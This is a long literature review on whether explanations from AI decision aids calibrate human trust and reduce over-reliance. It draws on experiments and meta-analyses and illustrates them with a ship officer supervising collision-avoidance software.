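Many researchers assume that explanations increase trust, an idea known as the explainability-trust hypothesis. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (2025), a review, reports that building trust is often given as a main purpose of explainability, but that only about 5% of explainability studies include an evaluation centred on people.

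The case for raising trust is that people may not use autonomous systems they distrust. Ranjan and colleagues cite a 2021 poll in which 65% of people worldwide said they would feel unsafe in a self-driving car, and they expect similar attitudes towards ships. In 2025, Osaka Metropolitan University announced an AI model that calculates the collision risk from all the vessels in an area and explains its decisions. The university said explainable AI "should help human actors trust autonomous systems more". If a collision-avoidance system is safer than an officer working alone, but crews keep switching it off, explaining its decisions could prevent collisions by persuading them to leave it on.

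This argument depends on the system being good. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) points out that explanations can also help people recognise wrong predictions, and that researchers who aim only to build trust neglect this use. If a system has a serious fault, users should trust it less, and an explanation that kept their trust high would do harm.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) makes this objection precise. It calls trust "warranted" if it results from the system's trustworthiness. Researchers could in principle test this by changing how trustworthy the system is and seeing whether trust changes too. Suppose engineers secretly degrade the radar tracking, but the software still explains its turns just as confidently in the language of the COLREGs. If the officer's trust stays the same, it was unwarranted, even if the original system was excellent.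 By the same reasoning, distrust of a system that can't do its job is warranted, and its developers should want users to distrust it. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) likewise argues that the goal should be calibrated trust.

Few people on either side would defend trust in a bad system. Atf and Lewis themselves urge developers to focus on trustworthiness, and *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025) treats trust as necessary for adoption but argues that it should be appropriate rather than as high as possible. The disagreement matters when designers choose what to measure. A team that judges its display by trust scores has little reason to tell officers that the system is weak on fishing grounds, because that would probably lower the scores.

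Researchers can build the same preference into their reviews. Ud Din and colleagues count a rise in trust as a positive result and a fall as a negative one, so the loss of trust among radiologists who saw poor heat maps counts as negative. The radiologists were right to trust the AI less if the maps showed that it was looking in the wrong place, but mistaken if the AI was sound and the maps misrepresented it. The review's method counts both cases the same way. None of the ten studies that Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed tried to establish how much trust would have been appropriate.

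An explanation can be worth giving even if it lowers trust. Ranjan and colleagues describe an experiment in which 30 people used a partly automated car. Those who had received an explanation of the system's limitations reacted faster and steered more safely when the system failed to act.

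## Do explanations help people tell good advice from bad?

On average, explanations do little to improve the accuracy of people who already have an AI system's advice. They often make people more willing to follow that advice, whether it is right or wrong. They have helped people catch errors mainly when the explanation showed the error and checking it took less work than redoing the task.

### Accuracy with and without explanations

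Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks, in which people choose among fixed answers. People who received an AI's prediction with an explanation were more accurate than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but more accurate than people who received the prediction alone by only 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). This means that a random person given the prediction and explanation would be more accurate than a random person without help about 64% of the time, and more accurate than a random person given the prediction alone about 53% of the time.

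Even the overall advantage of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated the studies for risk of bias from problems such as poor randomisation or selective reporting. The advantage was 0.28 in high-risk studies but only 0.05 in low-risk studies, too small to distinguish from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall advantage fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

The type of explanation made no significant difference. The effect was 0.11 for explanations that show how much each input counted towards the answer, 0.07 for similar past cases, and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which show what would have to change for the AI to answer differently. Haag suggests that how well an explanation's form suits the task matters more than its type. However, *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which examples were the only type of explanation that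 improved people's performance, with both tabular data and text.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), an earlier analysis of nine articles, found a non-significant advantage of 0.07 over AI alone. Its prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in another study would probably fall, ran from −0.59 to 0.74. A particular explanation could therefore do considerable harm or considerable good. The two analyses share some studies, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

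Both analyses pooled accuracy scores, which can rise even if people get no better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose a collision-avoidance system makes 80 sound proposals and 20 bad ones, and an officer follows 80% of the sound ones and 40% of the bad ones. If she chooses badly whenever she rejects a sound proposal and well whenever she rejects a bad one, she makes 76 right choices. If explanations are then added and she follows 90% of the sound proposals and 50% of the bad ones, she makes 82 right choices, although she follows more bad advice than before. When a system is usually right, anything that makes people follow its advice more often will tend to raise their accuracy.

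### Explanations as a sign of competence

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed this problem in earlier experiments that had attributed better decisions to explanations. The AI in those experiments was more accurate than the people it advised, who would have done even better by copying all its answers. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT).

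On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 88% for those who also saw the words behind the answer highlighted. On both the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

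One possible reason for this pattern is that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, instead of working through its content. An officer might react this way to a message that cites the crossing rule.

The book reviews were an exception, because explanations for them improved people's accuracy when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes on the reviews were easy to spot. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less after seeing a few obvious mistakes.

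The researchers also tried to make people more sceptical when the AI's confidence was low, by showing them the case for its second choice as well as its first. People then agreed with the AI less often, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that confidence scores helped people judge when to rely on an AI but didn't make their final answers more accurate. Their 72 participants used census data to guess whether various people earned more than $50,000 a year, then chose whether to keep their own answer or use the AI's. Those who saw confidence scores used the AI's answer more when its confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see the scores used it about equally often at every confidence level. Accuracy didn't improve because the cases on which the AI was unsure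 were also hard for people.

A second experiment replaced the scores with a chart showing how each fact had influenced the prediction. The chart had no detectable effect on when people switched, but only nine people took part, too few to rule out a useful effect.

An officer may have more to contribute than these participants did. Zhang and colleagues tried to give some of them an advantage by withholding marital status from the AI, but this lowered the AI's accuracy only from 84% to 83%. An officer who sees a fishing boat that the software can't detect has a much bigger advantage.

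### Explanations as a way to check

People may also use an explanation to check the advice, but they have little reason to do so if checking is as much work as solving the problem themselves. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to work out which of four exits was the way out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, that route went through a wall.

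The highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people followed wrong suggestions in mazes 10 or 25 squares across, but it reduced this over-reliance in mazes 50 squares across. Solving a maze that large takes much more work than following a coloured line to see if it crosses a wall.

The format of the explanation also mattered. Some participants received the same route as a list of moves, such as "left, up, right", and had to match each word to the maze. They followed wrong suggestions about as often as people with no explanation. Another version turned the route blue where it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion, but it was shown to only 15 people.

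Over-reliance also fell when each correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is partly a choice, with people weighing the effort of checking against what they gain from being right. This could explain why many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations, since an explanation of a text saves no effort if it takes as long to read as the text itself.

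In the mazes, however, every wrong suggestion came with an explanation that visibly broke a rule. The message about the tanker contains no such error. A route drawn on the chart would be quicker to check, but an officer would still have to compare it with the view from the window, since the chart doesn't show the fishing boat.

### Making people think first

Designers can also change when people see the advice. "Cognitive forcing" measures interrupt quick judgements and make people think a problem through. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such measures with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

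Two of the designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. The other three were cognitive-forcing designs. One had people decide before seeing the advice and then let them revise their decision, another made them wait 30 seconds for the advice, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button. These three worked about equally well.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
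|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance but did not make people more accurate overall. When the AI was wrong about a meal, people given cognitive forcing still did much worse than people with no AI.

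The AI's errors in this experiment resemble the case of the fishing boat. The AI failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrate, and its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised. People could have found the error by comparing the list with the photograph, just as an officer could notice a lamp with no matching symbol on the screen, but they rarely did. The explanations may not have caused people's mistakes, though. Every group that received advice also received an explanation, so the advice alone might have misled people just as much.

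People didn't necessarily like the designs that helped them. Those who trusted the AI more, or liked using it more, tended to do worse when it was wrong. If a shipping company lets its officers choose their own display, they could therefore pick the one that makes them worst at catching errors.

Later attempts to make people more cautious have had similar problems. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities from images with a language model's help. The researchers tried a permanent warning, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that hinted at the answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions but generally didn't improve appropriate reliance, which suggests people also rejected more good advice. In some conditions, people became more confident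 after wrongly relying on the AI.

### Explanations from language models

Most of these experiments used highlighted words, charts or prepared text. Language models can now argue fluently for almost any answer, including a wrong one. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered eight factual questions with help from an AI that was wrong on half of them. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

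| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which is probably why people agreed with wrong answers more than right ones when neither came with an explanation. Adding explanations raised agreement with both. People rated the explanations at about 5.5 on a seven-point scale, whether they supported a right answer or a wrong one.

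Sources alone worked better, raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones. The links mostly led to accurate information, so people who opened them could find out when Theta was wrong, but 189 of the 308 people never opened one.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that put the share at about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it didn't. As in the mazes, visible errors helped people reject wrong answers, but most people still missed or ignored them.

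Professional training doesn't stop people from following bad advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease. The physicians then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but gave up 23 right ones.

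When the model was wrong, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. This is a correlation, since the researchers didn't assign physicians to see convincing or unconvincing sources. Physicians who already found the model's answer plausible may have been readier to see support for it. Every physician also saw both the answer and the sources, so the overall gain doesn't show how much the sources contributed.

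The best recent evidence in favour of explanations comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 people LSAT questions with advice from ChatGPT-5, choosing the questions so that the advice was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the advice followed it 62.5% of the time when it was right, and found the right answer 27.5% of the time when it was wrong. With explanations written by the model, those figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. Total accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, well above the model's 60%. The explanations helped people both use good advice and recover from bad advice, as useful explanations should.

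The result needs repeating with more people, since each group had only 20. The paper also gives identical statistical results for recovery from errors and for accuracy, so one is probably a mistake. Expert-written explanations from Bansal and colleagues' study helped less than the model's own.

The gain also didn't extend to visual puzzles. In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, 27 people solved puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 49% after they saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. A verbal argument may be easier to check against a written question than against a pattern of shapes. But the two tasks also used different AI models, so the type of task may not fully explain the difference in results.

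### From the laboratory to the bridge

These experiments differ from a watch at sea in ways that could make explanations either more or less useful. Bansal and colleagues' participants spent about 17 seconds on each review and about a minute on each LSAT question, and their answers were final. An officer has longer, and accepting a bad proposal doesn't immediately cause a collision. In the crossing, the 30-degree turn points the ship at a fishing boat two miles away. At 16 knots, the ship would take about seven and a half minutes to reach the boat if it were barely moving.

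The officer can use that time to correct the mistake, but her options shrink as she waits. Immediately turning another 20 degrees to starboard would clear the boat by about 0.7 miles. If she didn't notice the boat until it was half a mile away, the same turn would clear it by less than 0.2 miles, even before allowing for the time a large ship takes to respond. She also can't return to her old course, because that would take her back towards the tanker.

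To notice in time, she has to keep looking after she accepts the turn. In the study of Theta, people wanted to ask a follow-up question 71% of the time when a right answer came without an explanation or sources, but only 28% of the time when it came with an explanation. The drop was almost as large for wrong answers. If a message about the tanker satisfies an officer in the same way, she may stop searching the water ahead while she still has time to correct an error. Final answers in an online experiment can't show whether this happens.

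Classification tasks also differ from ship navigation because rejecting good advice is about as bad as following bad advice. In a maze, someone who rejects a right suggestion chooses a wrong exit. A ship's officer who rejects a sound 30-degree turn may choose an equally safe one of 35 degrees, so under-reliance often does little harm, while following a bad proposal could kill people. Haag's meta-analysis covers only tasks with fixed answers, and Haag warns that its results may not apply to decisions on a continuous scale, such as how far to turn.

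Errors were also far more common in these experiments than they should be on a ship. The simulated advisers were wrong between 16% and 50% of the time, often enough for people to learn to expect mistakes. With a system that is wrong once in a hundred proposals, an officer could go for weeks without seeing a bad one. The laboratory results may therefore underestimate how readily she would accept a bad proposal. But she has far more at stake than a 50-cent bonus, which should make her check more carefully.

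Ship systems also combine several sensors, and a display can show whether they agree. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested a similar display with 240 people who judged used-car prices. The AI combined an assessment based on photographs with one based on technical specifications. Its advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two assessments agreed. People followed the advice more when they could see that the assessments agreed, including when the advice was wrong, but seeing a disagreement made no difference to their decisions.

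Agreement between a ship's radar and AIS is evidence that a vessel is where the screen shows it, so an officer has good reason to pay attention to it. But it isn't evidence about vessels that neither has detected. A display reporting that both sensors agree on a tanker's position might reassure the officer that the whole turn is safe, when the danger is a wooden boat that both have missed.

Asking officers to decide first might work better on the bridge than it did in an online task. An officer who chooses her own turn before seeing the system's would need to look at the traffic, and might see the boat's lamp before the software has suggested that the way is clear. A 30-second delay would matter little in the crossing, but in heavy traffic she may need the proposal immediately, when she has the least time to check it.

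## How does existing trust change the use of explanations?

How much an officer already trusts a collision-avoidance system may affect how they use its explanations. Experiments show fairly clearly that trust affects how people use a system's advice. Its effect on whether they read explanations is much less certain, and the few relevant findings conflict.

### Trust as a readiness not to check

Some philosophers define trust as a willingness to rely on someone without monitoring them. A parent who trusts a babysitter, for example, doesn't phone every half hour. In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) apply this idea to doctors. They say a doctor fully trusts an AI system if she believes it is trustworthy and therefore relies on it with little or no checking. Ideally, her belief rests on good evidence and would change if the system got worse.

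Whether people check a system can depend on more than whether they believe it is trustworthy. A careful doctor may keep checking the system because they think it is trustworthy only under supervision. An enthusiast may stop checking because colleagues praised the system or because it is easy to use.

On this account, explanations increase a doctor's trust only if they justify her in checking less. Ferrario and Loi doubt that they can. An explanation of one diagnosis doesn't show how often the system is right, which developers can establish better by testing it on many cases. And a doctor who reads an explanation to judge a diagnosis is checking the system, so using explanations well means more monitoring. Some doctors may check less after reading explanations, but Ferrario and Loi think they would be wrong to.

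They see a better case for explanations when patients have to trust a doctor and an AI working together. If a dermatologist and an AI disagree about a skin lesion, and a map shows that the AI based its answer on pixels far from the lesion, the dermatologist has good reason to keep her own diagnosis. The explanation makes the pair more reliable even though it doesn't improve the AI. Patients can therefore trust the pair partly because the doctor doesn't fully trust the AI. Similarly, the crew of a nearby yacht could have more confidence in a container ship if its officer examines each proposed turn.

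This only works if explanations help people catch errors, and in Haag's meta-analysis, adding them to the AI's advice barely improved on the advice alone. The dermatologist's map is a favourable case, because she can see the fault at a glance. Ferrario and Loi's doubts about the doctor's own trust may be too broad. An officer who has learned from an explanation that the software uses only radar and AIS might be justified in checking it less in open water, although she would still need test results to know how well it performs there.

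Their account also suggests why a trusting officer might skip explanations. Suppose reading one takes ten seconds and would expose half of all bad proposals. If 1 proposal in 100 is bad, as in the earlier open-water example, she would have to read about 200 explanations to catch one bad proposal, which would take 33 minutes. On the fishing ground, where 20 in 100 are bad, she would need to read about ten, which would take less than two minutes. An officer who trusts the system as much on the fishing ground as in open water would therefore underestimate the value of reading explanations there by a factor of 20.

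### When checking is a duty

An officer of the watch must keep checking a system she trusts, although doctors may be free to stop. The collision regulations require a proper lookout whatever she thinks of the software, and *Developing Human-Autonomy Teaming Strategies for Maritime Cyber Security Resilience* predicts that supervision will remain mandatory even for fully autonomous ships.

Ferrario and Loi discuss the opposite case, a doctor who would like to supervise an AI but isn't free to. They don't count this as full trust, because the lack of checking has nothing to do with the doctor's beliefs. By the same reasoning, an officer who checks only because the rules require it may trust the system completely, so the amount of monitoring on a bridge is a poor guide to trust.

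However, the rules can't ensure that she looks carefully. She can stand at the window for four hours without comparing a proposed turn with the water ahead. Trust can affect which checks she makes, such as opening an explanation or searching along the new heading for unlit boats. It could also affect which ship gets attention ashore, where one master may oversee several.

### Complacency and its opposite

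Researchers call it "complacency" when people check automation too little because it has seemed reliable. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people fly a simplified simulator while automation monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people caught only about a third of the faults it missed. When its reliability rose and fell during the session, they caught about four-fifths. People who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them, so complacency seems to arise only when other tasks compete for attention. On a ship, that would make it more likely in a busy strait than on an empty ocean.

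The automation in that study gave no explanations, and the researchers inferred complacency from missed faults. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, measured trust directly, just before each piece of advice. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and made a final decision. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Laypeople answered science questions, and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms.

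Doctors who had first disagreed with the AI switched to its wrong diagnosis 26% of the time when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected the AI's correct diagnoses 68% of the time, compared with 40% otherwise. The correlation between trust and switching ranged from 0.80 to 0.95 across the three versions of the task.

These correlations aren't comparable to the average of 0.15 that Patton found between trust and dependence, though they look far stronger. Srinivasan and Thomason pooled the decisions made at each trust level and correlated the averages, which removes most of the differences between individuals. Their result shows that people as a group switch more often when trust is high, but it doesn't mean that a trust rating can predict what a particular officer will do next.

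### First impressions

Early experience with a system can affect trust long afterwards. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) reports an experiment in which 111 people reviewed 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods. Each photograph came with a simulated AI's label and a map of the body parts that supposedly led to it. Nineteen of the labels were right. Some participants saw all the right labels first, and others saw all the wrong ones first.

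The order of right and wrong labels strongly affected trust among people who had studied entomology. Those who saw the right labels first began with high trust and lowered it as errors appeared, while those who saw the errors first began with low trust, which rose only slightly even though every later label was right. One wrote that the system had become much more accurate by the end, but that its early mistakes were "too scandalous". Novices trusted the system too much in either order, probably because they couldn't recognise the errors. An experienced officer who sees a bad proposal on her first watch with a good system might likewise dismiss it, while a cadet might not notice the error.

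Nourani and colleagues also observe that people tended to consult the explanations when they met an error, but not necessarily when the system seemed right. One would expect this if trust makes people check less. But the evidence is weak, because participants had to rate every explanation and the paper gives no separate count of how often they consulted them.

A later experiment suggests the opposite. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021), 110 students used a video search tool to check whether kitchen staff in cooking videos were following rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. Some students began with rules the tool handled well and others with rules it handled badly. About half received explanations, including links to the video segments each answer was based on.

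Students who saw the tool's strengths first made more mistakes, whether or not they had explanations. Those who had explanations also reported using them more than students who saw the tool's weaknesses first. If seeing the strengths first raised students' trust, then higher trust was associated with more use of explanations. One possible reason is that the video links saved work as well as giving reasons, so students who liked the tool used all of it, while those who doubted it watched the videos themselves. Similarly, an officer who distrusts the software may ignore its message and look out of the window.

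However, the difference in use is uncertain because it comes from the students' own ratings. The analysis also appears to treat three ratings from each of 54 students as if they came from different people, which would make the result look more certain than it is. The tool's logs show that students with explanations ran fewer searches per rule, but they don't show that trust affected how much students read.

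First impressions don't always matter this much. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) reports two larger experiments with 713 people in total. Participants saw blurred photographs with a box showing where an AI had supposedly found a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, the AI was right 60% of the time overall, but its accuracy rose from 40% to 80% for some people and fell from 80% to 40% for others. The order had a small effect on how closely people agreed with the boxes and none on how much they said they trusted the AI. In the second experiment, which spread the change over two sessions, the effect on agreement disappeared.

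These participants had to judge every explanation, and a box around a face is quick to check. First impressions may do more harm when people can skip the explanation or can't tell whether it is right. Whether people want explanations also depends on more than the system's early record. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people valued them more when the task was harder and the explanation was easier to understand. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who already know the answer need an explanation less. The people who most need explanations may also be the easiest to mislead, since in that study those who were unsure whether they could solve a problem seemed the most likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with a short explanation.

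### Explanations after a failure

A visible mistake can make people reject a system that is usually right. Researchers call attempts to reverse this "trust repair", and explaining the mistake is an obvious method. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) tested this method in three studies with students at Cameron University. The students used an automated aid to help them decide whether photographs of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier.

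The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless they had learned why it might err. One reason they were given, quoted in the review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), was that the shading from a tree can look like a human figure. Such reasons increased both trust and reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted.

The students could have used this reason to calibrate their trust by doubting the aid on photographs with deep tree shadows and following it on the others. But the reason gave no information about how often the aid failed. It may have worked more as an excuse, making each error seem understandable whether errors were rare or common. An officer who learns that waves hid the fishing boat from the radar has reason to trust the system less on fishing grounds, but if she simply forgives the mistake, the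 explanation has restored trust that she was right to lose.

Warnings about a system's weaknesses can also have the opposite effect. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested whether examining an AI's errors in a debugging exercise would help people rely on it more appropriately. The results didn't support this, and they suggested that seeing the weaknesses could lead people to rely on the AI too little. The exercise made errors prominent, whereas the soldier studies gave a reason for them, which can make errors seem forgivable.

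Improving the system may not be enough to restore trust. *Most people don't trust automation*, a researcher's account on a Dalhousie University blog, describes a study in which trust did not recover as the automation improved. The researchers gave people no direct feedback on its performance, so anyone who had stopped assessing it themselves couldn't know it had got better.

Explanations timed to moments of low trust have had more success. In one of Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, people saw a few sentences supporting the AI's answer only when their trust was 4 or lower. At those moments, their rejection of good advice fell by 13% to 31%, and the accuracy of their final decisions rose by 10% to 19%. These improvements in how people used the advice are more useful than a higher trust score. But people who received an explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, so some of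 the benefit may have come from the extra time.

### How trust and explanations might reinforce each other

These findings suggest that misplaced trust sustains itself. The table shows this for an officer who has come to trust the software too much.

| Step | What happens to the officer | Evidence for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Experience → trust | Two hundred sound turns raise her trust | Good: several experiments, though the size of the effect varies |
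| Trust → attention to explanations | She stops opening the messages | Conflicting, and mostly self-reported |
| Attention → understanding | She doesn't learn that radar can miss wooden boats | Mixed |
| Understanding → reliance | She accepts turns on a fishing ground as readily as in open water | Limited |
| Reliance → new experience | Most turns end well, so she sees no reason to change | Mainly conjecture |

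The evidence on understanding is mixed because people can read an explanation and learn little from it. After using the cooking tool, students correctly predicted how it would classify new images about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Explanations did not improve their predictions, but students who had them were more confident. Bauer and colleagues (2023) found that explanations did change how people understood a task, both in an investment game and among property experts estimating prices. But people learned selectively, favouring what they already believed, so misconceptions could persist and even build up. An officer who thinks the software detects everything might read "no other vessels affected" as confirmation.

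Better understanding can improve reliance, as it did for the drivers who had learned the limits of their partly automated car. The soldier studies show that an accurate reason can also increase reliance on a poor aid. Trust also affects reliance directly, even without an explanation, so persuading the officer to read more explanations wouldn't necessarily break the loop.

The last step may be the most important at sea. Srinivasan and Thomason's participants learned the right answer after every problem, but an officer who accepts a turn towards an unseen fishing boat may never learn that it was dangerous, because the boat moves away or passes unnoticed a few hundred metres off. She would remember a near miss as another success. Distrust could sustain itself in a similar way, because an officer who rejects every proposal never sees how the software's turns would have worked out.

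### Always on, on request or triggered

A display can show explanations all the time, on request or at times the system selects. If explanations are always on, officers see them even when they don't doubt the system. But an officer who trusts the system can ignore a message that appears with every turn, or take it as further evidence that the system is competent. Constant explanations also helped less than timed ones in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, and made the doctors' decisions less accurate. Showing explanations all the time could therefore leave over-trust unchanged or make it worse.

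Explanations on request spare the officer unnecessary reading, but they only help if she asks for them. An officer who trusts the system too much has no reason to ask, which is probably why most people in the study of sources never opened a link. An officer who has stopped trusting it may not ask either. Explanations on request suit an officer who is unsure, provided she can judge the answer.

The system could also trigger an explanation when the person's trust is extreme. When trust was above 8 out of 10, Srinivasan and Thomason showed people reasons why the AI might be wrong, and over-reliance at those moments fell by 10% to 23%. In the science task, a forced ten-second pause with no added reasons also reduced over-reliance. But the simulated AI was right only 64% to 71% of the time, so trust of 9 or 10 was nearly always too high. On a ship whose software is right 99% of the time in open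 water, the same trigger would mostly interrupt officers whose trust is justified, and they could learn to dismiss the warnings. It would also fail to activate for an officer whose trust is moderate but still too high for a fishing ground.

The system would also have to know how much the watch officer trusts it. Participants reported their trust after every problem, which would be impractical on watch. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's behaviour during the task but couldn't reliably identify when it was high or low.

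Alternatively, the system could give explanations when particular events occur. Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems*, point out that workload jumps when something unexpected happens and the operator can't understand what the automation is doing, and they propose transparency as a possible remedy. A ship's system could, for example, explain a turn that departs from the planned route or one it makes when its sensors give conflicting readings, although an officer surprised by the turn would have little time to read the explanation.

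Event triggers depend on the system recognising that something is unusual. In the crossing, the software has not detected the wooden boat, so it would not warn the officer. If she had learned to expect an explanation whenever something was wrong, she might even take the lack of one to mean that the way was clear.

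## What should an automated system show its supervisor?

Designers have to decide what a system reports, as well as when. The software on the container ship could display what it has detected, what it plans to do and why, what it expects to happen, and how sure it is, but an officer may have only a minute to read the screen. Two models can help designers choose what to include. Much of the experimental evidence comes from military research on people who supervise unmanned vehicles.

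### Three levels of transparency

Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model (SAT) in 2014. An "agent" here is software or a robot that acts with some independence. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, describe three levels of information about it:

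- Level 1 is the agent's current state, goals and plans.
- Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it takes into account.
- Level 3 is what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain those projections are.

Each SAT level supports one of Endsley's levels of situation awareness: perception, comprehension and projection. Endsley's levels describe a person's understanding and build on one another. The SAT levels describe information on a screen, so a designer could show an agent's projections without its reasons.

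In the crossing, a level 1 display would show the planned route and the new heading after the 30-degree turn. Level 2 would add that the tanker is crossing from starboard, that the ships would pass 0.2 miles apart without the turn, and that the container ship must keep clear. Level 3 would show that after the turn the ships should pass about 1.7 miles apart in 14 minutes, or about a mile apart if the tanker slows to 8 knots.

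Level 2 is an explanation that arrives while the officer can still act on it, so experiments with SAT test transparency and explanation together.

Chen and colleagues later extended the model so that information also flows from the person to the agent. For example, a supervisor who sees that a plan depends on an unimportant constraint could tell the agent to ignore that constraint. On the ship, an officer who had spotted the wooden fishing boat could mark it on the chart, and the software would recalculate the turn.

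### Four stages of automation

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work of automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They also ranked automation on a ten-level scale of independence, which *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) summarises. At level 5 the system acts if the person approves, as when the officer accepts a proposed turn. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action in time. From level 7 up, the system acts on its own. These higher levels differ mainly in what the system reports to people afterwards, and at level 10 it ignores them.

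The model helps designers decide what to automate. van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, suggest using the four stages to decide what to display as well, and give a ship's anti-collision tool as an example. In the crossing, their suggestion might look like this:

| Stage | What the software does | What the screen could show |
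|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Combines radar, AIS and camera data | A box around the tanker, with the sensors that detect it |
| Analysing it | Identifies the tanker and predicts its track | The vessel type, the CPA of 0.2 miles and a collision warning |
| Choosing an action | Compares possible turns | Several safe turns, with the best one highlighted and the time each would cost |
| Carrying it out | Steers the ship | The time until the turn starts, then the ordered and actual headings |

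The first row matters most in the case of the fishing boat. The software has failed to detect the boat, so the analysis, the proposed turn and the projected passing distance would all look normal. If the screen also showed the unprocessed radar picture, the officer might notice that wave echoes fill the area along the new heading and search that area by eye.

The stages also raise the question of whether the system should propose a turn at all. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance but made people worse at coping when it failed, especially once the automation went beyond analysing information to choosing actions. A screen that warns of the tanker but lets the officer choose the turn might therefore keep her better prepared for a fault.

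### Experiments with unmanned vehicles

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the SAT levels on people directing a group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The simplest showed basic information about the plans, the next added the agent's reasoning, and the fullest added projections and uncertainty.

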